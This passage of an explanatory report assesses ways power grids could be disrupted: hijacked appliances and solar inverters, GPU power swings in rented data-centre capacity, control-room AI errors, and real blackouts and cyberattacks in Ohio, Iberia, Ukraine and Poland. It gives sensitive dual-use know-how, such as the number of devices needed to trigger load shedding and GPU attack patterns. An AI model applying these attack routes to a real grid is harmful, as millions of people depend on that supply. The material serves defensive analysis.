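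Utilities also had engineering reasons to hesitate. EPRI warns that a relay may fail to distinguish a disconnected generator from one responding to a large but ordinary change in demand. Such an error would disconnect a healthy power station, possibly when the grid most needs it. According to Power Magazine, one utility's study had suggested that the fix could make the grid less reliable, and the two installation programmes were meant to show otherwise. Four years after the test, EPRI also found that most utility protection staff knew little about Aurora. Aurora's clearest effect was therefore to make the industry examine and report on a danger, and there is much less evidence that it made generators safer.

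### A grid attacked through its customers

An attacker might not need to reach a utility's equipment. In the frequency formula, a sudden rise in demand has the same effect as a sudden loss of generation, and household appliances are easier to reach over the internet than breakers are. In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) asked what would happen if someone hijacked a large number of air conditioners, water heaters and other high-wattage appliances and switched them on or off together. The largest precedent they cite for such a botnet, or group of hijacked devices, is Mirai, which consisted of about 600,000 cameras, video recorders and routers that attackers used to flood websites with traffic.

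The study assumed that the attacker already controlled the appliances. It counted an air conditioner as 1 kilowatt and a water heater as 5, then simulated two different grids. The first was a standard teaching model with nine buses (points where power lines, generators and customers connect) and 315 megawatts of demand. It is a simplified version of the western American grid, where demand is several hundred times higher. When demand in the model rose by 30%, every generator disconnected and the whole grid lost power in under ten seconds. Causing that rise took about 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 water heaters. The researchers also simulated a black start (restarting the grid after a total blackout) and found that a 10 to 20% rise in demand could make it fail.

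Their second model, which used real data on the Polish transmission network, produced the study's most alarming result. At the summer peak of 2008, a 1% rise in demand, which took 210,000 air conditioners, caused 263 lines to fail one after another and cut off 86% of demand. At the summer peak of 2004, the same rise caused one line to fail and cut off no customers, and a 10% rise cut off 46% of demand. The researchers think the 2008 network did worse partly because more of its lines were already heavily loaded.

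Soltan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully model the controls that contain a failure after it starts, so their cascades may represent only the worst case. They also note that air conditioners take 10 to 15 seconds to reach full power, which makes a sudden jump in demand hard to produce, and that all the hijacked appliances must be on the same grid, whereas Mirai could use devices anywhere in the world.

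### The reply that added protection

Huang, Cardenas and Baldick repeated the exercise a year later in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (2019), this time including protection systems. They modelled a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 buses and about 82 GW of demand, which its operator did not allow them to name. Their program simulated the first seconds after an attack, calculated which relays would act and when, and fed the result back into the simulation until nothing more disconnected.

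The researchers first simulated a 15% rise in demand on the nine-bus model without load shedding. The frequency fell until all three generators disconnected. When they added the automatic relays that real grids have, the relays cut off 5% of demand, then 15% in total, and the frequency recovered. Every generator stayed on, and the load on the one line that the attack had overloaded returned to a safe level.

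The results on the large grid were similarly mild compared with those of the earlier study:

| Study | Grid model | Sudden change in demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soltan and colleagues | Nine buses, 315 MW | 30% rise | All generators disconnect |
| Soltan and colleagues | Poland, summer 2008, 21 GW | 1% rise | 263 lines fail, 86% of demand cut off |
| Soltan and colleagues | Poland, summer 2004, 18 GW | 10% rise | 11 lines fail, 46% of demand cut off |
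| Huang and colleagues | North American region, 82 GW | 1% rise | Nothing disconnects |
| Huang and colleagues | Same region | 10% rise | Relays shed 5% of demand, no cascade |
| Huang and colleagues | Same region | 30% rise | Relays shed 25% of demand, parts of the grid drift to different frequencies |
| Huang and colleagues | Same region | 30% fall | 25% of generation disconnects, then frequency recovers |

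On this grid, the 1% rise takes about 820,000 air conditioners, the 10% rise more than eight million and the 30% rise about 24 million. A botnet the size of Mirai, with all its devices in this region, would raise demand by about 0.7% if they were air conditioners and 3.6% if they were water heaters. Soltan and colleagues estimated that smart thermostats controlled about 35 million air conditioners in all of North America in 2018, so the 30% attack would have needed roughly two-thirds of them in a single region. There are more connected appliances now, and large data centres can also change their demand suddenly, but 30% of demand is still a very large share for one attacker to control.

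Operators must run a grid so that it survives the loss of any single line or generator. Texas, for example, keeps at least 2,700 megawatts in reserve in case two nuclear reactors stop together, and 1% of its peak demand was about 700 megawatts. Huang and colleagues were therefore surprised that a 1% rise in demand could bring down the Polish grid, and they concluded that the Polish model did not meet this standard. Soltan and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, arguing correctly that extra demand spread across a country loads the lines differently from a lost power station. But as Huang and colleagues point out, demand spread evenly should raise the flow on most lines by only about 1%. Demand forecasts are also commonly wrong by 1%, and Poland did not lose most of its electricity in the summer of 2008. The 86% figure is therefore poor evidence about a properly run grid.

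The reply is not conclusive either. The earlier model removed a line as soon as it exceeded its rated capacity, but in the reply's large model, the overload relays do not begin to act until the current is twice the line's limit. This may be close to how such relays work, but a line carrying less than that can still overheat, sag into a tree and short-circuit. Huang and colleagues mention this danger but do not simulate it. They also assume that every relay works as intended, though they acknowledge that past blackouts have begun when a relay did not.

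One of their reassuring results is also narrower than it appears. They simulated an attacker who raised demand and then cut it sharply, and the frequency settled just below the level at which generators disconnect immediately. Under the study's rules, however, generators would also disconnect if the frequency stayed at that settled level for half a minute. The researchers correctly claim only that no generators disconnected immediately, but a longer simulation might have shown them disconnecting later.

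*MaDIoT 2.0* (2022) accepts that earlier research found existing protection sufficient to prevent large-scale harm, but argues that an intelligent attacker who knew more about the grid and its current state could mount more sophisticated attacks. Such attacks lack one advantage that Soltan and colleagues had claimed for the original, that it required no inside knowledge. Access is also harder, because the attacker must learn a good deal about the grid as well as control the appliances.

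Operators can prepare for such attacks too. *Protecting the grid against MAD attacks*, by the *BlackIoT* researchers, proposes ways to set each generator's output in advance so that a sudden change in demand overloads no line, or so that operators can quickly clear any overload. Route Fifty (2019) reports that on a 39-bus model of New England, this made the grid robust to a 9% rise in demand and raised operating costs by about 6%. That is a high daily cost for protection against an attack nobody has yet carried out. The same article cites an official at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory who considered such attacks unlikely, though they could become more likely.

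### Can hacked thermostats burn out transformers?

Demand attacks also appear in the literature on AI risk. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI could give terrorists abilities that only highly skilled operatives or states now have. As an example, they write that hackers could make digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes, "creating damaging power surges that burn out transformers", and that transformers can take years to replace. They cite no source for the claim.

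The two simulation studies support the first part of the claim. Someone who controlled enough thermostats could suddenly change demand, and on a large enough scale this could cause load shedding or, on a badly stressed grid, cascading failures. Neither study simulated a transformer burning out. In both, the harm comes from lines and generators disconnecting, which normally protects heavy equipment.

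The claim also seems to confuse two kinds of transformer. The ones that take years to replace are the large units in substations and power stations. Each contains many tons of oil and steel, which usually take hours to heat up, and relays disconnect it if the current gets too high. A small transformer that serves a few houses is more vulnerable. Suppose it supplies ten homes, each with a 3-kilowatt air conditioner that runs a third of the time. If the air conditioners run at different times, the transformer carries roughly 10 kilowatts. If a hacker makes them all run at the same time, it carries 30 kilowatts for a third of the time and nothing for the rest. The average load is the same, but heat in the windings rises with the square of the current, so the windings produce about three times as much heat as they would at a steady 10 kilowatts.

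A small transformer that was already overloaded on a hot evening might fail under this treatment, unless its fuse blew first. If many failed at once, a utility could run short of replacements, and some streets might wait a long time for power. That would be a problem, but a much smaller one than losing the large units. The claim, as Hendrycks and colleagues state it, goes well beyond what either study found. It might still be possible to destroy large transformers this way, but showing it would require a model of how they heat up and how their protection responds, or a test on a real one.

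### Solar inverters and the three-gigawatt limit

A similar attack could use solar panels to disrupt supply. Many of Europe's solar inverters connect to their manufacturer's online service, which can monitor them, update their software and in some cases change their output or switch them off. Someone who controlled such a service could cut generation on thousands of roofs at once without entering a utility's network.

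Planners designed the mainland European grid to survive the sudden loss of 3 GW. A typical home solar system produces around 5 kW in full sun, so about 600,000 of them would have to stop together to reach that limit. If clouds held them to 60% of full output, it would take a million, and at night they produce nothing, so stopping them would have no effect. Solar farms use far larger inverters, so an attacker who could reach those would need to stop far fewer. The European Union has more than 300 GW of solar panels, so 3 GW is less than 1% of the total. For comparison, 600,000 water heaters switching on together would add 3 GW of demand.

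These numbers are uncomfortably small, but a loss above 3 GW wouldn't necessarily cause a continental blackout. The grid should survive a 3 GW loss without cutting anyone off, and beyond that, load shedding would begin if the frequency fell far enough. In the simulation by Huang and colleagues, a grid much smaller than Europe's lost only 5% of its load when demand suddenly rose by 8.2 GW. The European grid might respond differently because it has different reserves and weak lines. Adrian Dabrowski and colleagues studied how sudden rises in demand would affect the European grid's frequency, but Huang and colleagues point out that they treated all its generators as a single machine. Such a model can't show one region separating from another.

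Inverters can also affect the voltage in their own district, so a smaller number might cause local trouble if they were all in one place rather than spread across the continent. But any one attacker could reach only part of the installed total, because the panels use inverters from many manufacturers and not all of them accept remote commands.

How long the effect lasted would depend on what the attacker did to the inverters. If the attacker had only ordered them to stop, the manufacturer could restart them once it regained control of its service. If faulty software had permanently disabled them, technicians might have to visit hundreds of thousands of roofs. The country would then be short of solar power for months, but operators could restart the grid from other power stations long before the repairs were finished.

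## Data centre demand and control-room AI as existing links to the grid

In the Polish simulation, the attacker had to hijack 210,000 air conditioners to change national demand by 1%. Data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI, have already cut one region's demand by nearly 4% within minutes without being attacked. AI also reaches the grid through software that utilities install themselves to forecast demand, advise operators or control equipment.

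### Why thousands of chips draw power in step

Developers train large AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. A single training job can use more than 100,000 of them. Each GPU works through its own share of the data and calculates how the model's internal numbers should change. The GPUs then exchange and combine their results, and none can begin the next round until the slowest has finished.

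*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI and the chip designer NVIDIA, describes how this affects electricity demand. A GPU draws nearly its maximum power while it calculates, but its power can fall almost to the idle level while the chips exchange results. Households in a town switch their kettles on and off at different times, which keeps total demand fairly smooth, but the power use of all the chips in a training job rises and falls together, so the total can swing by tens or even hundreds of megawatts.

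In the production job that Choukse and colleagues measured, most of the variation lay between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or from one swing every five seconds to three swings a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that the basic rate stays roughly constant during a run but differs between runs with the size of the model and the hardware. The model being trained has no control over these swings, which result from how its developers divided up the work.

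### Why the rhythm matters

A grid has natural frequencies, like a weight on a spring. Generators in one region can speed up and slow down slightly relative to those in another, and the long lines between them act as the spring. If demand rises and falls at one of these frequencies, each swing adds to the last.

Engineers use a damping ratio, ζ, to describe how quickly such an oscillation dies away. If a simple oscillator is pushed repeatedly at its natural frequency, its movement grows to about 1/(2ζ) times what a steady push of the same strength would cause. That factor is 10 when ζ = 0.05 and 2.5 when ζ = 0.2. If ζ is negative, the oscillation grows without any further push until something limits it or disconnects.

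Choukse and colleagues list these natural frequencies. Regions swing against each other at less than about 1 Hz, and generators in the same plant or close together do so at about 1 to 2.5 Hz. The shafts of large turbines twist back and forth at about 7 Hz and above, and prolonged twisting can crack them. The measured training swings overlap with the regional and local oscillations but are slower than the shaft frequencies, although the paper describes them as close to both. An abrupt swing also contains weaker components at multiples of its basic rate, so a 3 Hz swing could include some variation at 9 Hz. The paper doesn't measure how much of this faster variation reaches a turbine. Shaft damage is possible, but there is better evidence for regional oscillation.

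Part of that evidence comes from an accident in January 2019, when a faulty gas-fired unit in Florida drove an oscillation of about 200 MW that spread through the eastern North American grid and stopped only when the unit came off line. It caused no serious disruption, but Choukse and colleagues point out that a large training job could drive the grid with considerably larger power swings. *Rented Oscillations* (Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites sustained oscillations that a data centre itself started on the network of Dominion Energy, a utility in Virginia.

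The three companies examined several remedies. Their software, Firefly, keeps the GPUs' power from dropping during each exchange by giving them pointless calculations. It slowed training by less than 5%, but it wastes energy and ties up other processors. NVIDIA's newer chips can hold their power above a set minimum and limit how fast it changes. When the researchers simulated this on their recorded job, with the minimum at 90% of a chip's rated power, energy use rose by 10.5%. Each chip's power could still vary by a fifth of its rating, so a 100 MW job could not keep within a 10 MW limit. Batteries in the server racks waste much less energy, because they charge during the exchange and discharge during the calculation, but they cost money and take up space.

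Choukse and colleagues recommend combining chip settings with batteries and a monitor. The monitor would slow the job if a dangerous rhythm appeared and disconnect circuits as a last resort. The companies have an interest in presenting the problem as solvable, but little reason to exaggerate it. The last resort has a drawback, because disconnecting a large data centre abruptly removes its demand from the grid.

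### When data centres leave the grid together

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230,000-volt line in Virginia. Automatic controls tried several times to reconnect the line, but the short circuit was still there each time. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* records six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault cut nearby voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal for no more than 66 milliseconds. The line's protection worked correctly.

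About 1,500 MW of demand, all from data centres, then disappeared, though no utility equipment had disconnected them. Data centres have uninterruptible power supplies, usually batteries, which run the computers when the voltage dips until it recovers or a backup generator starts. Some data centres also count the dips and, after about three in a minute, switch to backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. Roughly 1,260 MW of the demand dropped off the grid at the third dip, sixteen seconds after the first, and did not return for hours.

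With less demand, the frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. That rise was less than a tenth of the way to 60.5 Hz, where generators in the western United States start to disconnect. The voltage rose to 7% above normal, so operators switched off equipment that supports voltage. NERC concluded that the event posed no serious danger at that size but that the risk would grow with the data centres.

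At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took a 230,000-volt line in northern Virginia out of service. PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of thirteen states, reports that 2,970 MW of data centre demand switched to backup power. With less power flowing, the voltage rose, which caused the loss of another 1,099 MW of demand in a small cascade among customers instead of power lines. PJM's total demand fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, a drop of 3.8%.

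PJM's operators ordered generators to produce less and were back within their limits in nine minutes, when the standard allows thirty. The computers ran on backup power, and PJM reported no significant effect on reliability. Still, one ordinary fault had caused a drop in demand larger than the 3 GW sudden loss that planners designed the mainland European grid to survive.

In *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (POWER Magazine, 2026), Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues that each data centre's settings make sense for that building, but thousands of nearly identical devices all react to the same dip because their designs are copied. Protection engineers normally set devices to act in sequence, so that the one nearest the fault acts first. Savalia wants data centres to do the same, but admits that some existing equipment can't. He also cites a NERC report that counted two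 losses of data centre load above 1 GW in 2025.

### Rules for large computing loads

On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, about computing loads. It had seen large reductions and oscillations in these loads that happen within seconds and leave "little or no room for real-time responses", according to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026). The alert set out seven actions in areas such as modelling, testing and protection. Grid companies had to answer 33 questions about the actions by 3 August, but they face no penalty for failing to carry them out, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

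On 16 July, six days before the Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by the end of the year. The October draft covered computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100,000 volts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM sent proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

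The first set will not include a requirement to stay connected through brief dips, the rule that would most directly have prevented the Virginia losses. PJM expects NERC to add it in 2027. Texas has had such a requirement since 1 August 2026, and PJM has asked FERC to approve its own to prevent a repeat of 22 July, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026).

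### The study behind the cloud-account headlines

If data centres can affect the grid by accident, someone might also use them to affect it deliberately. Fadilpašić (2026) wrote in *Experts warn hackers could shut down entire power grids*, on the news site TechRadar, that hackers could do this by hijacking cloud accounts. The research behind the article came from Zhejiang University in China, and a hardware-security conference accepted it, according to The Hacker News' *New Bit2Watt Attack Could Let Cloud Tenants Disrupt Power Grids* (2026).

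In *Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026), the attacker needs only an ordinary customer's access to rented GPUs, and runs programs on them that switch between heavy work and idling. A stolen account would also work, but at the prices the researchers quote, renting a thousand GPUs costs at most about $3,000 an hour. Some of the GPUs they measured could change their power draw thousands of times a second, far faster than the swings in the production training job. These changes distort the smooth wave of alternating current, and the electronic controls in solar inverters can amplify the distortion at certain frequencies.

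The paper's main results come from a simulated 1 MW local grid that got 90% of its power from solar panels and similar sources. When the power draw of a thousand GPUs rose and fell together, current distortion reached 46.8%, compared with a recommended maximum of 13%. The damping ratio fell to −0.27, so oscillations grew instead of dying away. The effect was weaker with less solar power, but distortion was still 19.6% when solar and similar sources supplied a tenth of the power.

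Ji and colleagues acknowledge that this simulation is a worst case. Every GPU switches at exactly the same moment, which they admit is hard to achieve, and the GPUs make up about a quarter of local demand. The simulated power swing may also be too large. The printed formula makes the GPUs' combined power vary between 250 kW and minus 150 kW, but GPUs cannot feed power back into the grid. Either the formula contains a misprint or the simulated attack is stronger than the chips could produce.

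The claim about large blackouts rests on a separate simulation of the European transmission network, in which a disturbance equal to 2% of demand disconnected 1,238 lines and cut off about 81% of demand. On a 300 GW system, 2% is 6 GW, or six thousand times the size of the simulated local grid. The researchers assume this disturbance and do not show how rented GPUs would produce it. Their result also resembles the 86% loss in the earlier Polish simulation, which Huang and colleagues traced to a grid model that did not meet normal operating standards. PJM lost 3.8% of its demand in July 2026 without a cascade of line failures. This makes an 81% loss hard to accept without more detail about how the model treats reserves and protection, although one grid's survival on one morning doesn't prove that Europe's would survive.

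Besides running simulations, Ji and colleagues built a test grid of about 8 kW, with six GPUs, household appliances and a solar inverter fed by equipment that imitated solar panels. The servers' power supplies absorbed much of the fast variation, but some passed through and reappeared upstream as slower distortion at the backup power unit. The researchers report distorted power in this test but no blackout, and they did not attack any production system.

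### Slower swings and a supercomputer

Alexakis and colleagues think the fast variation described in *Bit2Watt* would mostly die out inside a data centre's electronics. They studied slower swings, below about 5 Hz, which pass through the electronics and can match the natural frequencies of the transmission network. In their scenario, an attacker rents many machines under false identities and runs training jobs that look merely inefficient.

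They tried a version of this, with permission, on one of the world's twenty fastest supercomputers, varying the work on some of its ordinary processors once a second. In a laboratory about a kilometre away that shared the same substation, the voltage swung by 0.2 volts at the same rate. That is about a thousandth of mains voltage, far too little to cause problems, but it shows that a pattern created in software can spread from a real computing centre to the local electricity network. In their grid simulations, megawatt-scale swings pushed generators' controls to their limits, which made the oscillation worse, but they have not shown this on a real grid.

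They also found that a data centre's demand may swing strongly without any attacker. In their model, demand varies by 12% of its average when a facility runs many unrelated training jobs. It varies by 29% if three jobs, repeating at 0.9, 1.2 and 1.4 Hz, use 40% of the power, and by 58% with a single job or a fully coordinated attack. Two jobs come back into step every 1/Δf seconds, where Δf is the difference between their rates, so the jobs at 0.9 and 1.2 Hz line up every 3.3 seconds.

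The remedy therefore doesn't require catching anyone. Alexakis and colleagues propose shifting the timing of jobs so that their power swings cancel, though this slows computing somewhat. They tested this with real power equipment connected to a simulation of the Saudi grid.

Even a successful attack of this kind is far from a takeover. The attacker can raise and lower demand only where they have rented machines, and loses that ability as soon as the data centre stops their jobs. The effects would last longer only if the attack damaged equipment or caused a blackout.

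### AI in the control room

Utilities can give the software they install more or less authority. A program that forecasts tomorrow's demand only gives operators information, and one that recommends which power station to start leaves the decision to them. If the program can start the station itself, its mistakes affect the equipment directly.

Most grid operators have used AI only for forecasting and advice. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 70% used AI to plan and maintain equipment and 54% to plan the grid's development, but only 23% used it in daily operations such as forecasting demand. Operators were sceptical about relying on it for critical decisions. Adoption may have risen since, but CSIS also cites a study of twelve valuable uses of AI, which found that even the most mature were not used at scale in the United States.

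The national laboratories are working on faster analysis. In November 2026, Duane Verner of Argonne National Laboratory said that a new AI model of the grid had done calculations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can (MeriTalk, 2026). He was describing demonstrations, and MeriTalk gives no accuracy figures.

If the speed holds up, operators could check far more of the possible pairs of failures. A grid with 5,000 lines has about 12.5 million pairs. Testing them all at one second each would take 145 days, but at 4,000 times the speed it would take 52 minutes. Operators could then see which pairs would be dangerous that afternoon, whether a storm or an intruder caused them.

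AI also shows promise for restoring power after an outage. CSIS expects it to help by combining large amounts of live and forecast data, and better storm forecasts already help utilities send out repair crews in advance. During a black start, such a tool could test the next step before operators take it, for example by predicting whether reconnecting a district would pull the frequency down too far. AI can also use weather data to estimate how much power a line can safely carry, because wind cools the line. Utilities usually assume a cautious fixed limit instead. CSIS puts the cost of congested lines in the United States at more than $20 billion a year.

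### How an error could become physical

If the software overestimates the wind when estimating a line's capacity, operators may overload the line and start a cascading failure. A bad demand forecast causes harm more slowly, by leaving too little generation in reserve if a power station later fails. Operators may notice either mistake, but they are less likely to if they have grown used to the software being right.

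Virtual power plants give software more direct control, because they operate thousands of home batteries, car chargers and thermostats as if they were one power station. The US Energy Department projects that they could meet 10 to 20% of peak demand by 2030, according to CSIS. In the simulation by Huang and colleagues, a sudden 10% rise in demand triggered load shedding, and virtual power plants can switch appliances without hijacking them. Many companies would share that control, so one faulty program should affect only part of the total unless several companies use the same supplier. A fault could also be accidental, as when an AI agent damaged a controller by mistake in a laboratory test.

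In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies in several other countries published joint principles for using AI in operational technology (OT). The agencies ask operators to understand how AI can fail, use it only where the benefit justifies the added risk, test it, make someone responsible for it, and keep human oversight and a safe fallback. CSIS makes similar recommendations, including trials on a digital copy of the grid before wider use.

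Human oversight works well for next-day forecasts but much less well for decisions that must take effect within seconds. For those decisions, it is safer to limit in advance what the software can do and to keep protection relays outside its control.

### No reported attack by either route

None of these accounts describes an outage that someone deliberately caused through data centres or utility AI. Equipment failures started both Virginia events, and CyberInsider describes *Bit2Watt* as mainly a proof of concept, not an attack seen in practice.

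The lack of reports is better evidence that no one has caused a large blackout this way than that no one has tried and failed. A customer who made a data centre's demand swing by a few megawatts without effect might go unnoticed. Ji and colleagues found that routine monitoring smooths out most of the fast changes, and Alexakis and colleagues think a data centre's operator could hardly tell a slow attack from inefficient training. An attack that caused a large blackout would be much harder to miss, because investigators would compare recordings from across the grid to find where the blackout began.

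## Investigations of real blackouts and of attacks on power systems

After a large blackout, investigators collect recordings from hundreds of substations and power stations and work out, often to the second, what disconnected first and why. The North American blackout of 2003 and the Spanish and Portuguese blackout of 2025 both began without an attacker. The official investigations of these blackouts are the best evidence of how far a failure can spread and how long recovery takes. Investigations of attacks show that intruders have so far caused much less disruption.

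### Ohio, 14 August 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working. The last alarm arrived at about 14:14. Operators depend on alarms because nobody can watch thousands of measurements at once. Nothing on the screens showed that later alarms were missing, so the operators assumed all was well.

The fault then spread to other programs. At 14:41 the server that ran the alarm program failed, and its work, including the stalled program, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed thirteen minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds. FirstEnergy's IT staff restarted the first server at 15:08 and thought they had solved the problem, but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working again. The operators first told the IT staff about the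 alarms at 15:42.

By then FirstEnergy had lost three 345,000-volt lines, each after touching a tree that the company had allowed to grow too tall. The first line disconnected at 15:05 while carrying only 44% of its rated limit, but each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Staff at neighbouring companies noticed the failures and phoned to ask about them. FirstEnergy's operators had no matching alarms and did not recognise what was happening.

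At 16:05:57 another large line disconnected, and the failures soon came too fast for anyone to stop them by hand. Within about seven minutes, some 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario were without power, and the grid had lost 61,800 MW of demand. Some US customers waited four days for power to return, and parts of Ontario had rotating power cuts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost to the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion, at most a tenth of the cost of the $100 billion attack that some risk analysts try to forecast.

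The operators had time to prevent this. Just before the first of the three lines failed, the grid could still have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures. The investigators estimated that the operators might have stopped the cascade by cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05. That is about 2.4% of the demand that the cascade eventually cut off.

The investigators' interim report found no evidence of malicious insiders or outside saboteurs, according to the trade publication IT World Canada. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) warns against blaming the alarm program or a tree, because people and organisations had failed to prevent both problems. FirstEnergy had already decided to replace the software, and it had not cut the trees. The reliability rules it broke were voluntary at the time, but Congress made such rules enforceable in 2005.

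An attacker's software can contribute to a blackout without sending any commands to breakers, by keeping operators from learning that the grid is in trouble. But this works only if the grid is already in trouble. If the trees had been shorter, the same frozen alarms would probably not have led to a blackout.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout spread much faster, and its cause was high voltage. In an alternating-current grid, some power, called reactive power, flows back and forth to sustain the magnetic and electric fields around lines and machines, but does no lasting work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, while equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A long high-voltage line absorbs reactive power when heavily loaded and produces it when lightly loaded, so voltage tends to rise when less power flows.

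ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes several weaknesses that combined that day. Power had been oscillating across the grid that morning. The operators damped the oscillations, but their methods left some lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations. Staff had to reconnect the coils manually, and at 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was in use.

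Power stations did too little to control the voltage. Many wind and solar plants kept a fixed ratio between their ordinary output and their reactive power, so they did not respond when the voltage changed. Some conventional stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, without penalty. Spain also allowed its 400,000-volt network to run at up to 435,000 volts, compared with 420,000 in Portugal, so the voltage could rise only a little further before generators disconnected to prevent damage.

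At 12:32:57, 355 MW of generation disconnected near Granada. It had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further. Another 727 MW disconnected nineteen seconds later near Badajoz, and 928 MW across five provinces a second after that. Each loss raised the voltage, which caused more generation to disconnect. By 12:33:19 the peninsula's grid had lost synchronization with the rest of Europe, and two seconds later its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. The sequence took 24 seconds. The trade site Digital Substation puts it at about 90 seconds, apparently because it counts from an earlier point.

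The first three losses total 2,010 MW, about a third less than the 3 GW that the mainland European grid should survive, but that limit concerns frequency, not voltage. Load shedding started automatically in both countries, but it could not stop a blackout caused by excessive voltage. Disconnecting customers reduces the flow on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

Mainland Spain and Portugal, where more than 50 million people live, lost their entire electricity supply, about 31,500 MW. A small area of southern France lost power very briefly, and the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. The disconnections that isolated Spain and Portugal also kept the failure from spreading, which is some evidence against the idea that one regional collapse would black out the whole continent.

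Digital Substation gives restoration times of 12 hours for Portugal and 16 for Spain. The Spanish figure covers only the transmission network. According to Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish transmission operator, all its substations had power again by 4 a.m. and it had restored 99.95% of demand by 7 a.m., about eighteen and a half hours after the blackout began. Restoration was much faster than in the slowest areas in 2003. In both blackouts, though, most of the heavy equipment was intact and no intruder was interfering with the repair.

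Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, said that nothing in the findings indicated a cyberattack, the Malaysian newspaper The Sun reported. He also denied that Spain's growing use of renewable energy had played a role. That is true only in a narrow sense, because the panel criticised the settings and rules that determined how renewable plants handled voltage. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary of the investigation, describes the remedies as technology that already exists.

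An attacker might have been able to cause the same failure. The amount of generation involved was worryingly small, and some of it came from solar plants of a kind that intruders have reached elsewhere. But the panel needed about ten months to explain why the voltage had gone out of control, even with recordings from the whole system. An attacker would have had to predict that loss of control or happen to choose the right day.

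### Ukraine, 2015 to 2022

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 230,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. This was the first blackout that investigators publicly traced to a cyberattack. The attackers had entered the companies' office networks months earlier through malicious emails. They stole employees' passwords, reached the SCADA systems and then opened breakers at dozens of substations while some operators watched it happen on their screens.

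The attackers also damaged communication equipment and wiped computers, which kept the companies from closing the breakers again from the control room, so crews drove to the substations and closed them by hand. Customers had their power back in one to six hours, but the companies worked without some of their remote controls for months.

The next attack came just before midnight on 17 December 2016 and hit a single transmission substation outside Kyiv. For about an hour, the city lost roughly 200 MW, about a fifth of its consumption at that time of night. This time malware sent the commands to the breakers, so the attackers did not need to click through the operators' screens. The attack is the closest real case to a program switching off part of a grid by itself, although people wrote the malware for this purpose and chose the target and the time.

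Dragos, an American industrial security company, argued in 2019 that the attackers had intended more than a one-hour outage. The malware also tried to disable protection relays. Dragos thought the operators would have hurried to restore power by hand without knowing that the equipment was unprotected, and a fault could then have damaged it. A mistake by the attackers kept this part from working. Dragos inferred the plan from the malware's code, and even if the relays had been disabled, damage would still have required a dangerous fault at the right moment. But the argument explains why the attackers built such elaborate malware for an outage that lasted only an hour.

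In April 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukrainian defenders and the Slovak security company ESET found a newer version of this malware at a regional energy company. The government said it had stopped the attack in time, and a Ukrainian official said that a successful attack would have cut off power to about two million people. In an early document, the government had reported that nine substations were temporarily switched off, but officials later called the document preliminary and mistaken. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

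A second attack that year did cause an outage. Mandiant, an American security company owned by Google, reported that intruders had used an energy company's own SCADA software to open breakers on 10 October 2022, the same day that Russia launched a large missile attack on Ukrainian infrastructure. Mandiant did not publish how many people lost power or for how long, and the effect of the intrusion may be hard to separate from that of the missiles that hit the grid.

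Western governments attribute these attacks to Sandworm, a group within Russian military intelligence. Ukraine suffered at least three successful attacks in seven years from an opponent with time, money and practice, and none is known to have caused a national blackout.

### Poland, December 2025

The Polish attacks took place on 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer response team, covers attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a large plant that generates electricity and supplies heat to almost half a million customers.

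At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged the devices that connect each site with its distribution company. The companies could no longer monitor or control the sites, but the turbines and panels kept producing power. CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too. Even if they had stopped all 30 farms, the national grid would have stayed stable. Some of the destruction was automated, but the automation was fairly crude. When it failed on one device, it did not continue to the others in that part of the network.

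At the large plant, someone had been inside the network since the spring, stealing data and looking for industrial systems, though CERT Polska could not confirm that the same people carried out the December attack. In December, the attackers launched a program that destroys files. It had started on more than 100 computers when the plant's security software stopped it. They tried again with a modified version, which also failed, and the plant kept supplying heat.

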